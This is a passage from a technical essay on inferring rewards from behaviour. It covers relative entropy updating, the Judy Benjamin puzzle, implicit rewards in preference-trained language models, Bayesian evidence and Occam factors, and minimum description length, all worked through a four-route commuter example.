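Other measures of distance between distributions exist, so relative entropy needs a justification. The best known is by Shore and Johnson, who argued in 1980 that any consistent method of revising a distribution to meet new constraints must give the same result as minimising relative entropy. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) credits them with seeing that one could write axioms for the method of updating instead of for a measure of information. In outline, the axioms require that solving the same problem twice gives the same answer, and that relabelling the possibilities or changing coordinates makes no difference. They also require that the result is the same whether we treat independent systems separately or together, and whether we handle information about separate subsets of the possibilities one subset at a time or all at once.

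The theorem is less secure than its reputation, even though each of these conditions sounds harmless. The trouble is mainly with independence. With the even baseline and the two averages, 0.8 and 0.6, minimum relative entropy multiplies the averages and gives the short, quiet route a probability of 0.48. If we instead minimise the relative entropy of the baseline from the new distribution, so that p and q change places, that route gets 0.494. Quiet routes are then favoured over noisy ones by 1.6 to 1 among short routes but only by 1.1 to 1 among long ones. This looks like a violation of independence, since nothing in the data linked length to noise.

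But one can read the axiom as applying only when we know that the traveller decides on length and noise separately. The answer must then be a product, and since 0.8 × 0.6 is the only candidate, both measures pass. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, adopt this weaker reading and show that, for identical systems, it narrows the choice to a family of measures with one free parameter, η. They attribute the original complaint to Karbelkar and to Uffink. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) traces Shore and Johnson's stronger conclusion to an assumption they made inadvertently, and *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) reports that their original requirements allow the whole family that Uffink described. *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* (2013) raises separate doubts about the fourth axiom and cites counterexamples by Skyrms.

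Caticha and Giffin try to close the gap in two steps. They first argue that η is universal, even if we start by allowing each system its own value. A system on Earth and another in a distant galaxy are independent, and a joint inference about both must use a single η, so their values must be equal. The same argument applies to every other system on Earth, so they all share one value. Caticha and Giffin then argue that statistical mechanics uses η = 0 and works for everything near thermal equilibrium, so the universal value must be zero, which gives ordinary relative entropy.

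The argument assumes that one rule applies to every problem of inference. Someone who doubts this has no reason to choose a method for inferring a commuter's tastes based on how gases behave. For reward inference, though, the choice of measure matters little. Changing the measure moved a probability from 0.48 to 0.494, while changing the baseline reversed the sign of a preference.

### Updating a distribution over behaviour

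Reward inference can update a distribution over behaviour or over rewards. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, update a distribution over behaviour. Their main aim was practical. Most earlier methods needed the transition probabilities, which a robot often lacks, or had to solve a full planning problem for every reward they tried, which is often too much computation for a robot.

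Let τ be a trajectory of fixed length, f(τ) its feature totals and Q(τ) its probability under a baseline policy. Boularias and his co-authors choose the distribution over trajectories with the least relative entropy from Q, among those whose average features come within a tolerance ε of the demonstrated ones. The result is the tilt

P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z

and one finds θ by climbing the gradient: observed features minus expected features, minus ε for a positive weight or plus ε for a negative one. The tolerance comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, so it shrinks as demonstrations accumulate.

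The expected features are the difficulty, since they depend on the unknown transitions. Here the method uses importance sampling. The learner collects trajectories by following any convenient policy π, and then takes a weighted average of their features, in which a trajectory's weight is proportional to

(U(τ) / π(τ)) exp(θ · f(τ))

U(τ) is the product of the baseline's action probabilities along the trajectory, and π(τ) is the same product for the sampling policy. The transition probabilities cancel because they multiply both the trajectory's probability under the model and its probability of being sampled. If the learner samples from the baseline itself, the fraction is 1 and only the exponential remains. As usual with importance sampling, the estimate is noisy when a few trajectories carry most of the weight.

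They tried the method on three problems. In a simulated car race with 5,100 states and ten expert demonstrations, it recovered a reward close to the true one, and so did a version of maximum entropy IRL that first estimated the transition probabilities from random trajectories. A nearest-neighbour method that copied the expert's actions needed about 100 demonstrations to drive equally well. In a 50 by 50 grid where moves failed 30 per cent of the time, maximum entropy with estimated transitions never learned that the goal was valuable, because its model of the grid was too inaccurate. The new method found a reward similar to the true one from the ten demonstrations and only ten random trajectories.

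The third problem was ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. From ten motion-captured successful human attempts and 290 features, the method learned a reward that, after 1,000 sampled trajectories, led to a simulated catch every time. A model-free version of maximum margin planning, used for comparison, needed more samples. These results are good evidence that one can infer rewards without knowing the transitions. None of the experiments compared baselines, so they provide no evidence about which baseline to choose.

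As with maximum entropy, the tolerance pulls the weights towards zero, but a weight of zero now means behaving like the baseline. With a tolerance of 0.1 in the four-route example, any baseline share of quiet trips between 0.5 and 0.7 gives quiet a weight of zero, but a share of 0.8 still gives it a weight of −0.54. The tolerance makes an observer cautious only about departures from the baseline, so the observer may still conclude that the traveller dislikes quiet.

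Relative entropy IRL also has the older maximum-entropy method's bias towards gambles, because it too varies the outcomes of chance events along with the actions. Measuring the relative entropy of the actions alone removes the bias, but the method then needs the transition probabilities again.

### Updating beliefs about the reward

The same rule can revise the observer's beliefs about which reward the demonstrator has. Here it reproduces Bayes' rule, which makes the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigned to the data. Williams first derived this result, and Caticha and Giffin present a particularly clear version.

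Start with a joint distribution P_old(r, d) over rewards r and possible records of behaviour d. It combines the prior on rewards with the demonstrator model, which supplies the probability of each record given each reward. Then the record arrives, and it is d*. This is a constraint, namely that the new distribution must give d* a probability of 1. For any distribution that meets the constraint, the relative entropy from the old one is

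Σ_r P(r) ln (P(r) / P_old(r, d*)) = D(P(r) ‖ P_old(r | d*)) − ln P_old(d*)

The last term does not depend on P, and the term before it is zero when P(r) = P_old(r | d*), which is Bayes' rule. The minimum is therefore minus the logarithm of the evidence, so beliefs have to move further when the record was less probable.

*Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments* (Giffin and Caticha, 2007) shows that adding a constraint on the expected value of a function f multiplies the Bayesian posterior by exp(λ f) and rescales it. The order in which the data and the constraint are applied then matters. In the paper's example, a factory makes loaded dice on which a two is, on average, twice as likely as a five. Someone who buys one die and rolls it should use the factory's average to form a prior and then apply Bayes' rule, letting the rolls override the average. An engineer who rolls dice from the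 whole production line to learn about the factory should instead apply the average and the rolls together, so that the average still holds after the update.

The traveller is like the single die. If a survey finds that commuters in the city make 80 per cent of their trips on quiet streets, that average belongs in the prior for this traveller, and the 20 trips may override it. If we imposed the average on the final answer, we would be assuming that the traveller is typical.

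### The Judy Benjamin problem

Bayes' rule is the special case of minimum relative entropy in which the new information is an observed event. When the new information is a statement about probabilities, minimum relative entropy can give answers that many people find hard to accept. The standard example is van Fraassen's 1981 puzzle about Judy Benjamin, the heroine of the film *Private Benjamin*, who is lost during a war game. The area has a friendly Blue half and a Red half, and each half contains a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. She gives each of the four quarters a probability of 1/4. Before her radio goes dead, her own headquarters tells her that, if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters area.

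How likely is it now that she is in Blue territory? Most people answer that it is still 1/2, because the message concerned only Red. Minimum relative entropy gives 0.533. To see why, let b be the new probability of Blue. The relative entropy from the old distribution splits into two parts:

[b ln(b / ½) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b) / ½)] + (1 − b) × 0.131

The first part is the penalty for moving probability between Blue and Red. The second part is 0.131, the relative entropy of a 3-to-1 split from an even one, multiplied by the probability of Red. Raising b slightly above 1/2 barely increases the first part and reduces the second. The sum is smallest where ln(b / (1 − b)) = 0.131, or b = 0.533.

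Caticha and Giffin's axioms do not prevent this. Under their locality axiom, if information does not refer to a region, the probabilities conditional on being in that region should not change. Judy's two Blue quarters therefore remain equally likely given Blue, but the axiom allows the probability of Blue itself to change.

The same thing can happen with a reward. Suppose the baseline gives the four routes equal probability, and all we learn is that the traveller takes the quiet route on three quarters of long trips. The rule gives a reward of +0.27 to the long, quiet route, −0.82 to the long, loud one and 0 to both short ones. The predicted share of short trips rises from 50 to 53 per cent, although we learned nothing about how often the traveller takes them.

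The more serious complaint is that the shift is always in the same direction. *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 1997) points out that the probability of Blue rises unless the odds headquarters announces are even. If Judy knows in advance that some such message is coming, she should apparently raise her probability of Blue before she hears it. *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin* (McCutcheon) objects on the same ground that the rule violates reflection, the principle that a person's current belief should equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later.

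### What the defenders reply

One defence, which van Fraassen credited to Peter Williams, uses the extreme case. If headquarters announces that, given Red, Judy is certainly in the Headquarters area, this seems to mean that she is not in Red's Second Company area. Ordinary conditioning then removes one of the four quarters and gives Blue a probability of 2/3, as does minimum relative entropy. An updating rule that keeps Blue at 1/2 for every less extreme message must either jump at the extremes or disagree with conditioning there.

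Grove and Halpern answer that the message is an event if we describe the situation in enough detail. They give Judy beliefs about what headquarters believes, treating every distribution over the four quarters as equally likely beforehand, and then condition on the message being a true report. The probability of Blue stays at 1/2. McCutcheon considers their model unrealistic because it makes headquarters' probability for Blue more than 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as to lie below 0.001, even though headquarters might well have strong evidence that the patrol is in Red. He concludes that the answer in the extreme case should lie between 1/2 and 2/3, and that the story does not determine it exactly.

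In *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, Vasudevan (2020) defends the rule differently. He argues that Judy is being charitable to her informant by assuming that the report leaves out nothing relevant, rather than trying to stay as uncertain as possible. This makes sense of the rule, but the assumption fits poorly with a message that breaks off when the radio fails. It fits demonstrations even less well, since a commuter on the way to work is not reporting anything. It might hold for a teacher who picks examples to convey a reward.

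In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern ask more generally when such rules agree with conditioning in a full description that includes which messages could have arrived and when. Suppose first that the message assigns probabilities to non-overlapping sets that cover all the possibilities, such as 0.6 for quiet and 0.4 for loud. Minimum relative entropy then rescales the probabilities in each set to match the new total and keeps their proportions, which is called Jeffrey conditioning. This agrees with conditioning in the full description exactly when, within each set, every possibility was equally likely to lead to that message.

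Agreement with full conditioning is much harder to achieve when the sets overlap. They study messages that give probabilities for two sets that overlap without covering everything, such as "80 per cent short and 60 per cent quiet". They call such a message Jeffrey-like if updating on one of the two probabilities also gives the other its stated value. When two messages of this form are possible and either of them is not Jeffrey-like, minimum relative entropy cannot agree with full conditioning for both. With more than two possible messages, there are isolated exceptions.

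Our prediction before the message must be the average of our predictions after each possible message. Under the tilt, a message multiplies the probability of short routes by one factor, of quiet routes by another, and of short, quiet routes by the product of the two, up to a common scale. For the predictions to average correctly, each factor must average to 1 under suitable weights, and so must the product. With only two messages, this requires either the short-route factor or the quiet-route factor to be 1 for both messages.

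In the four-route example, a factor of 1 means a weight of zero. With an even baseline, updating on "80 per cent short" leaves the share of quiet trips at 50 per cent instead of the required 60, so the message isn't Jeffrey-like. With a baseline of 0.6 quiet trips, the share stays at 60 per cent and the message is Jeffrey-like. Of the three baselines in the table, only the one under which the traveller is indifferent to quiet meets the condition. This matters if we want the fitted distribution to be a rational prediction of tomorrow's route given what we heard, but it matters less if we only want to summarise how behaviour differs from the baseline.

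### Is a demonstration an event or a constraint?

We can treat the traveller's record as an event, "these 20 trips happened", or as a constraint, "the traveller's average is 60 per cent quiet". Suppose the traveller either likes quiet and takes quiet routes 60 per cent of the time, or is indifferent and takes them 50 per cent of the time, and we initially consider the two equally likely. The record is 1.5 times as probable if the traveller likes quiet, so conditioning on it raises the probability of that hypothesis from 50 to 60 per cent. If we instead require our expected share of quiet trips to be 60 per cent, we must be certain that the traveller likes quiet.

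The constraint does not depend on the number of trips. With 2,000 trips in the same proportions, conditioning would make us practically certain too, but with 20 it should not. A comment on the LessWrong post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* makes a related point about Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a frequency starting with all frequencies equally likely. The estimate is close to the observed average but not equal to it. After 12 quiet trips out of 20, the observed average is 60 per cent and the estimate is 13/22, or 59 per cent.

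Whatever the baseline, using the averages as a constraint gives the same best-fitting weights as conditioning on the record, because the weights that match the averages also maximise the likelihood. The choice matters when we ask how sure we should be of those weights, or whether quiet should have a weight at all. We should condition on a record of 20 mornings, because it is an event. A constraint suits a reliable long-run average, such as one from a traffic authority that has counted millions of trips.

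### Reward as a log ratio to a reference model

Developers of language models use relative entropy in the other direction, starting from a reward and producing a policy. A common way to train a model on a reward r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x, is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ D(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training, and τ, now a number, sets the price of departing from it. The best policy is again a tilt of the baseline, π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x). Solving for the reward gives

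r(x, y) = τ ln (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on this. It adjusts the model until the differences between log ratios fit people's choices between pairs of answers, without training a separate reward model.

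Suppose training raises the probability of a blunt answer from 0.10 to 0.30 and lowers the probability of a polite one from 0.50 to 0.40. With τ = 1, the implied rewards are +1.10 for the blunt answer and −0.22 for the polite one, up to the shared constant. The reward favours bluntness even though the trained model is still polite more often than blunt, just as the traveller with the 0.8 baseline dislikes quiet streets even though he mostly uses them.

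One can also calculate the ratio for each word or word fragment the model writes. If the policy is optimal for the penalised objective, each ratio multiplied by τ equals the reward for that step plus the rise in the value V from that step to the next, which is the true reward after potential-based shaping. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used such ratios to give credit to the individual steps of mathematical and programming solutions, though they trained only on whether the final answers were correct.

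In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that rewards in this form tend to generalise worse than those from a model with a dedicated output for the score. They attribute the gap to these rewards depending more on superficial features of the wording.

The formula also gives a reward for any pair of models, even if neither was trained from the other. If the reference chooses uniformly, the reward is the log-probability of the model's own behaviour plus a constant. Rawat and Rust gave this reward as an example of a perfect fit that explains little. If the reference is instead a model that was blunt with probability 0.60 and polite with probability 0.20, the same trained model has implied rewards of −0.69 for bluntness and +0.69 for politeness.

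## The Bayesian Occam factor: averaging over the rewards a model allows

Maximum entropy and minimum relative entropy set the weight on quiet to whatever value reproduces the traveller's average, unless we loosen the match by hand. Neither method tests whether 12 quiet trips out of 20 are enough to justify including that weight. A Bayesian observer assigns probabilities to the possible sizes of each weight and to whether the reward should contain it.

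### A distribution over rewards

Bayesian IRL uses Bayes' rule to combine a prior over rewards, P(R), with a demonstrator model, P(D | R). The result is the posterior, the probability of each reward given the record D:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the softmax model with a value Q* that assumes the demonstrator will act optimally after the current action. This assumption makes no difference for a one-step trip. They suggested a uniform prior when the observer knows only the range of the rewards, a normal or Laplacian prior centred on zero when most states probably have negligible rewards, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the range when a few states are goals and the rest are not.

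The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so they drew samples from it by a random walk over reward functions. At each step the algorithm proposes a neighbouring reward and moves there with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two posterior densities. It also keeps the current optimal policy, which usually needs only a little revision after a small change in the reward. (Their formula treats the softmax denominators as part of a constant, although the denominators depend on the reward. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) keeps them.) In random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect demonstrators, the average of the sampled rewards was closer to the true reward than the reward found by Ng and Russell's algorithm.

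The denominator P(D) cancels in the ratio of densities, so we can run the sampler without computing it. But P(D) is the evidence, which matters when we compare one set of features with another.

### The evidence for leaving quiet out

Let a model M consist of a set of features and a prior over their weights w. Its evidence is

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | w, M) P(w | M) dw

which is the probability of the record if we first draw the weights from the prior and then let a traveller with those weights choose. The ratio of two models' evidence is called the Bayes factor.

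In one model, the traveller is indifferent to noise and takes quiet routes half the time. In the other, the traveller has some fixed probability of choosing a quiet route, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand. Both models treat route length the same way and independently of noise, so it does not affect the comparison.

The indifferent traveller makes exactly 12 quiet trips out of 20 with probability 12.0 per cent. Under the other model, all 21 possible counts from 0 to 20 are equally probable, so 12 has probability 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. The evidence therefore favours the model without quiet by about 2.5 to 1.

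This happens even though the larger model, with a quiet share of 0.6, can fit the record 1.5 times as well. The larger model also gives probability to records with 3 or 19 quiet trips, which did not occur. A model's probabilities for all possible records must add up to 1, so a model that can fit almost any record cannot give much probability to the one that occurred. We don't need to add a penalty for extra weights, since a larger model can lose even when we consider both models equally plausible at the start.

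A third model allows separate tastes for quiet on short and on long routes, each with its own uniform prior. In this table, indifference counts as 1:

| Model | Best fit | Occam factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One taste for quiet | 1.496 | 0.265 | 0.396 |
| Separate tastes on short and long routes | 1.658 | 0.155 | 0.257 |

The evidence is the product of the other two columns. Each extra weight improves the fit and lowers the evidence.

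The evidence can also favour the larger model. The traveller took short routes 16 times out of 20, and the same calculation favours including a weight for short routes by about 10 to 1. If the traveller makes 200 trips in the same proportions, 120 of them quiet, the evidence favours including a weight for quiet by nearly 5 to 1. The best fit then makes the observed choices 56 times as probable as indifference does, which outweighs the Occam factor of 0.087.

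The results above all use the even baseline. With a baseline of 80 per cent quiet trips, the evidence from the 20 trips is about 2.1 to 1 in favour of giving quiet a weight, and that weight is probably negative. Comparing models by their evidence still requires choosing a baseline.

### Where the factor comes from

The Laplace approximation shows what determines the Occam factor. Let ŵ be the best-fitting weights and k their number. Near ŵ, the log-likelihood is roughly

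ln P(D | w) ≈ ln P(D | ŵ) − ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

There is no linear term because ŵ is a maximum. H is the curvature, that is, minus the matrix of second derivatives. The likelihood is therefore roughly a bell curve around ŵ, and if the prior hardly changes across the width of the curve, the integral is

P(D | M) ≈ P(D | ŵ) × P(ŵ | M) (2π)^(k/2) / √(det H)

Everything after the multiplication sign is the Occam factor. MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), derives nearly the same expression, but he expands the posterior, so H also includes the prior's curvature. With one weight and a flat prior, the factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. MacKay suggests thinking of the model as a collection of equivalent submodels, of which the data rule out all but one. The factor is then one divided by the number of submodels. The model with one taste for quiet is like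 a set of about four submodels, or almost twelve after 200 trips, when the data can distinguish finer differences.

For softmax choice the curvature has a simple meaning. The log-likelihood of n trips is n(θ · φ̃ − ln Z), in which only ln Z is curved. Its derivative with respect to one weight is, as before, the model's average of that feature, Σ p φᵢ. Changing another weight θⱼ changes each probability p at the rate p(φⱼ − E[φⱼ]), so the second derivative is

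Σ p φᵢ (φⱼ − E[φⱼ]) = Cov(φᵢ, φⱼ)

and H is n times the covariance matrix of the features. In the fitted model, quiet has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so 20 trips give a curvature of 4.8. The uniform prior on the share of quiet trips has a density of 0.24 in terms of the weight, at the best-fitting value. The approximate Occam factor is therefore 0.24 × √(2π / 4.8) = 0.27, and the exact one is 0.265.

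Trips of several steps work similarly. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) show in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the gradient of ln π(a | s) is the gradient of Q for the chosen action minus its average over all the actions. With a linear reward, the gradient of Q is the expected total of the features from that action onwards. Differentiating again and averaging over the policy's choices gives the covariance of those expected totals across the actions in each state, and the curvature is the sum of these covariances over the trip. Randomness in the transitions does not add to the curvature, because Q already averages over what happens after an action.

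So the penalty for a weight depends on how much the feature varies among the traveller's options. A toll that is the same on every route has zero variance, so including its weight in the model adds no penalty. (The Laplace approximation fails here, because the likelihood is flat in that weight and has no peak.) MacKay notes that the Occam factor measures the complexity of a model's predictions, unlike algorithmic complexity, which measures the length of a program. The Occam factor therefore does not penalise a long reward for terms that the behaviour cannot test. When the behaviour does test a weight, the width of the peak shrinks as 1/√n, so the log penalty grows as half the logarithm of n. Stating the weight to the precision the data allow takes the same number of extra nats.

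### Simple priors and most probable rewards

Two other practices resemble the Occam factor, and papers on IRL do not always distinguish them from it. One is to use a prior that favours simple rewards. An observer may centre the prior on zero, as Ramachandran and Amir suggest for sparse rewards, or give a lower prior probability to models with more features. MacKay calls a bias against complex models "a second sort of Occam's razor" and leaves it out of his calculations. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the Occam factor by the model's prior probability. If we thought beforehand that indifference to noise was three times as plausible as a taste for it, the odds against quiet would rise from 2.5 to 7.6, and the extra factor of three would come entirely from our prior probabilities for the models.

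We sometimes need such a prior. MacKay's example, taken from Jaynes, is the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which holds that the data had to be exactly what they were. Its evidence is enormous, but it belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, one for each possible record, so each must have a tiny prior probability. A milder version for the traveller is a model that fixes the weight on quiet at 0.41 in advance. It has no free weights, so its Occam factor is 1, and the evidence favours it over indifference by 1.5 to 1. Anyone who proposes it after seeing the record should split its prior probability between 0.41 and all the values they would have proposed for other records.

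The other practice is to report the single most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. This uses only the posterior's height, not its width, so it contains no Occam factor. With a normal prior centred on zero, the MAP weight on quiet is closer to zero than 0.41, but it is exactly zero only if there are as many quiet trips as loud ones. Choi and Kim show that many earlier IRL methods are MAP estimates under some choice of prior and likelihood. Maximum entropy IRL is one of them, with a uniform prior on the reward, so it keeps every weight that improves the fit.

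The most probable reward also depends on which variable we use to describe it. Under the uniform prior on the share of quiet trips, the most probable share is 0.6, which corresponds to a weight of 0.41. If we express the same prior and posterior in terms of the weight, the most probable weight is 0.37. The peak moves because changing variables rescales the density unevenly. The evidence is an integral, so it stays the same.

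### How much depends on the prior's width

The evidence is sensitive to the prior in a different way. Suppose the prior on the quiet weight is a normal distribution centred on zero. We can then vary its standard deviation and compare the model with indifference:

| Standard deviation | Most probable weight, 20 trips | Odds, 20 trips | Odds, 200 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.7 to 1 against quiet | 7.4 to 1 for quiet |
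| 10 | 0.40 | 14.5 to 1 against quiet | 1.2 to 1 against quiet |
| 100 | 0.41 | 145 to 1 against quiet | 12 to 1 against quiet |

(The uniform prior on the share amounts to a bell-shaped prior on the weight with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so its odds of 2.5 to 1 fall between those in the first two rows.) Observers often choose a wide prior to avoid influencing the result, but here the width largely decides it. Increasing the standard deviation from 10 to 100 hardly changes what we believe about the weight if there is one, but it multiplies the odds against there being one by ten. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, make this complaint with a similar general example, and write that anyone who uses the evidence must be "willing to defend every detail" of the prior.

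MacKay treats the prior as part of the model, so two models with the same weights but different priors describe travellers differently, and we can compare them by their evidence like any others. On 20 trips, the evidence favours a prior standard deviation of 1 over one of 10 by about 8 to 1. But if we choose the width that maximises the evidence on the same trips, it shrinks to zero, which gives the model without quiet. With 200 trips the best width is about 0.38, and the evidence then favours including quiet by 12 to 1. Choosing the width this way makes the prior less arbitrary, but because it uses the data, it makes the larger model look better than it would with a width fixed in advance.

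A good way to defend a prior, suggested by Gelman and colleagues, is to ask what behaviour it would generate. A standard deviation of 10 implies that almost two travellers in three would make the same choice between quiet and loud at least 99 times in 100, which is implausible. With a standard deviation of 1, about 95 per cent of travellers would have a quiet share between 12 and 88 per cent, which is much more reasonable. The wider prior is therefore a strong assumption about behaviour, even though it looks uninformative on the scale of weights.

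Llorente and colleagues point out that the evidence is an average of the likelihood, so it can never exceed the likelihood at the best fit. No prior can therefore make the 20 trips favour a weight on quiet by more than 1.5 to 1, though how strongly they count against it depends on the prior. More data can make up for a wider prior. Making the prior ten times wider divides the evidence by about ten however many trips there are, while the advantage in fit grows exponentially with the number of trips if the proportions hold. Starting from 200 trips, about 125 more would offset the tenfold widening.

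Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, reply that the sensitivity is appropriate, because the evidence measures how well a model's prior predicts the data. But it is the wrong measure of how well the fitted reward will predict future trips. A model with a very wide prior predicts the first few trips badly, which permanently lowers its evidence, even if the model learns quickly and predicts later trips well.

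They propose a partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, which uses the early data to update the prior and scores the model only on the rest. Suppose that six of the traveller's first ten trips were quiet, and six of the last ten. The last ten trips then favour indifference over the model with quiet by 1.1 to 1 if the standard deviation is 1, and by 1.2 to 1 if it is 10. Nearly all of the difference between 1.7 and 14.5 therefore came from the first ten trips. The remedy makes the comparison much less sensitive to the prior, but leaves very little evidence either way. I think this is the right conclusion to draw from so short a record when predicting the same traveller's next trips.

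### Averaging keeps what selection deletes

An observer who has to name one model will choose indifference and report a weight of zero on quiet. Averaging uses both models, in proportion to their probabilities. If we considered the two original models equally plausible beforehand, odds of 2.5 to 1 give a probability of 72 per cent that the traveller is indifferent to quiet, 23 per cent that they like it and 5 per cent that they dislike it. The predicted share of quiet trips tomorrow is 50 per cent under the indifference model, 59 per cent under the model with quiet and 52.6 per cent when we average the two.

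Even this small difference can change a decision. Suppose an observer must choose a street for the traveller, and two streets are alike except that one is quiet. The selected model provides no reason to prefer either. The average weight on quiet is 0.11, so an observer who averages will choose the quiet street, even if it is slightly longer. Ramachandran and Amir prove more generally that the policy that is optimal for the average reward has the smallest expected loss. This is because a fixed policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so averaging that return over the posterior gives the policy's return under the average reward.

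Choi and Kim argue for using the most probable reward rather than the average. In their example, five states form a chain with a true reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other returns to the left end. The demonstrator always tries to move right, which is optimal. The observer knows the three middle rewards and that the other two lie between 0 and 1. Even with a prior centred on the true values, the average reward makes it optimal to stay at the left end, while the most probable reward leads to the correct policy. The true reward at the right end is the highest allowed, so the average can only underestimate it.

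This is consistent with the theorem, which minimises the loss averaged over all the rewards the observer still considers possible. Under some of those rewards, the demonstrator's actions are mistakes. Choi and Kim judge the policy by the one reward that actually produced the data, and in their example the demonstrator made no mistakes. They also compared the two estimates in grids where moves failed 30 per cent of the time, using the correct prior. In a grid with 36 unknown weights, the policy from the average reward fell short of the demonstrator's by 2.21 and the policy from the most probable reward by only 0.16. In the three other settings where they report both, the gap was much smaller, for example 0.54 against 0.45. Part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of sampling, since the average came from a finite random walk.

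Even the average reward discards the spread of the posterior, which matters when mistakes are dangerous. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. They sample many rewards from the posterior and calculate, for each, how far the robot's policy falls short of the best one. They use a high percentile of these losses as a bound, with an allowance for the limited number of samples, and the robot can ask for more demonstrations if the bound is too high. They fix the scale of the weights because otherwise multiplying the reward by a constant could make the loss arbitrarily large. All their results use a uniform prior, so they do not show how much the bound depends on the prior.

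More recent work has mainly reduced the computation needed for posteriors or extended them to more unknowns. Earlier samplers proposed a reward and then solved a planning problem to find the values of the actions. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, which instead proposes the values and calculates the reward from them with the Bellman equation. This takes much less computation. ValueWalk scaled better than Ramachandran and Amir's sampler on problems with finitely many states, and on continuous problems it captured the posterior better than the leading approximate method. Wei and colleagues infer the demonstrator's beliefs about the transitions together with the reward, under a prior on how accurate those beliefs are. They report the most probable combination, but note that one could approximate the full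 posterior instead.

Neither method uses the evidence to decide which features belong in the reward. Bajgar and colleagues, like Ramachandran and Amir, drop it because it cancels when the set of features is fixed. One can compare sets of features by letting the random walk jump between models as well as between weights, an approach that Llorente and colleagues describe. If the models have equal prior probabilities, the share of time the walk spends in each model is proportional to that model's evidence, so the Occam factor affects the result without anyone calculating it. Llorente and colleagues warn that such walks are hard to tune and can be slow to move between models.

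## Minimum description length: the shortest account of reward and behaviour together

A Bayesian observer deciding whether quiet belongs in the reward must choose a prior over the size of its weight, and with 20 trips the width of that prior largely determines the answer. Minimum description length (MDL) counts bits instead of assigning degrees of belief, and chooses the reward for which describing the reward and the trips together takes the fewest bits.

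Rewards suit this approach because they can compress behaviour a great deal. Ng and Russell (2000, quoted by Rawat and Rust) wrote that the reward often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. A table of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' policy would need an entry for every road segment and every destination, whereas their reward had 22 weights.

### The two-part code

Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978 in the form of a two-part code. The rule is to minimise

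L(R) + L(D | R)

where L(R) is the number of bits that state the reward R, and L(D | R) is the number that state the demonstrations D once the reader knows R. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, argues that the second length has only one reasonable definition, −log₂ P(D | R). With any other code, the method could settle on a false hypothesis however much data arrived.

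But P(D | R) is undefined without a model of how a traveller with reward R behaves, and MDL does not supply one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, where they argue that the likelihood of a policy given a reward is undefined without a prior over planners. In practice, researchers use the softmax model, with its rationality coefficient and baseline, and compute description lengths from its predictions.

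We also have to fix the precision of the weights and a language for rewards, which here means a list of features and a code for saying which of them the reward contains. We must do this before we look at the record because afterwards, as Grünwald notes, one can always design a code that represents the whole record as the single digit 1.

The best precision follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of quiet trips among n, and let the code allow only shares that lie a distance d apart. Rounding the best-fitting share by an amount e lengthens the description of the trips by about n e² / (2p(1 − p)) nats, and e² averages d²/12. Stating one of 1/d possible shares takes ln(1/d) nats. The sum is smallest when

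d² = 12 p(1 − p) / n

For 12 quiet trips out of 20, the best spacing d is 0.38, so the code needs fewer than three possible values for the share. Since d shrinks as 1/√n, each weight takes ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant. A code that could state any count from 0 to 20 would use 4.4 bits for the share, about twice the ½ log₂ 20 = 2.2 bits that the formula gives without its constant.

An actual code of this kind could allow three shares, 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and use 1.6 bits to specify one of them. For route length, the best choice is 5/6. The 20 choices between short and long then take 14.5 bits, or 16.1 with the share included, against 20 bits without a weight. For noise, the best share is 1/2, which means the traveller is indifferent, so leaving the weight out saves 1.6 bits.

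### The four routes in bits

With the simple charge of ½ log₂ n bits per weight, the traveller's 20 trips give these totals:

| Features in the reward | Bits for the trips | Bits for the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Short | 34.4 | 2.2 | 36.6 |
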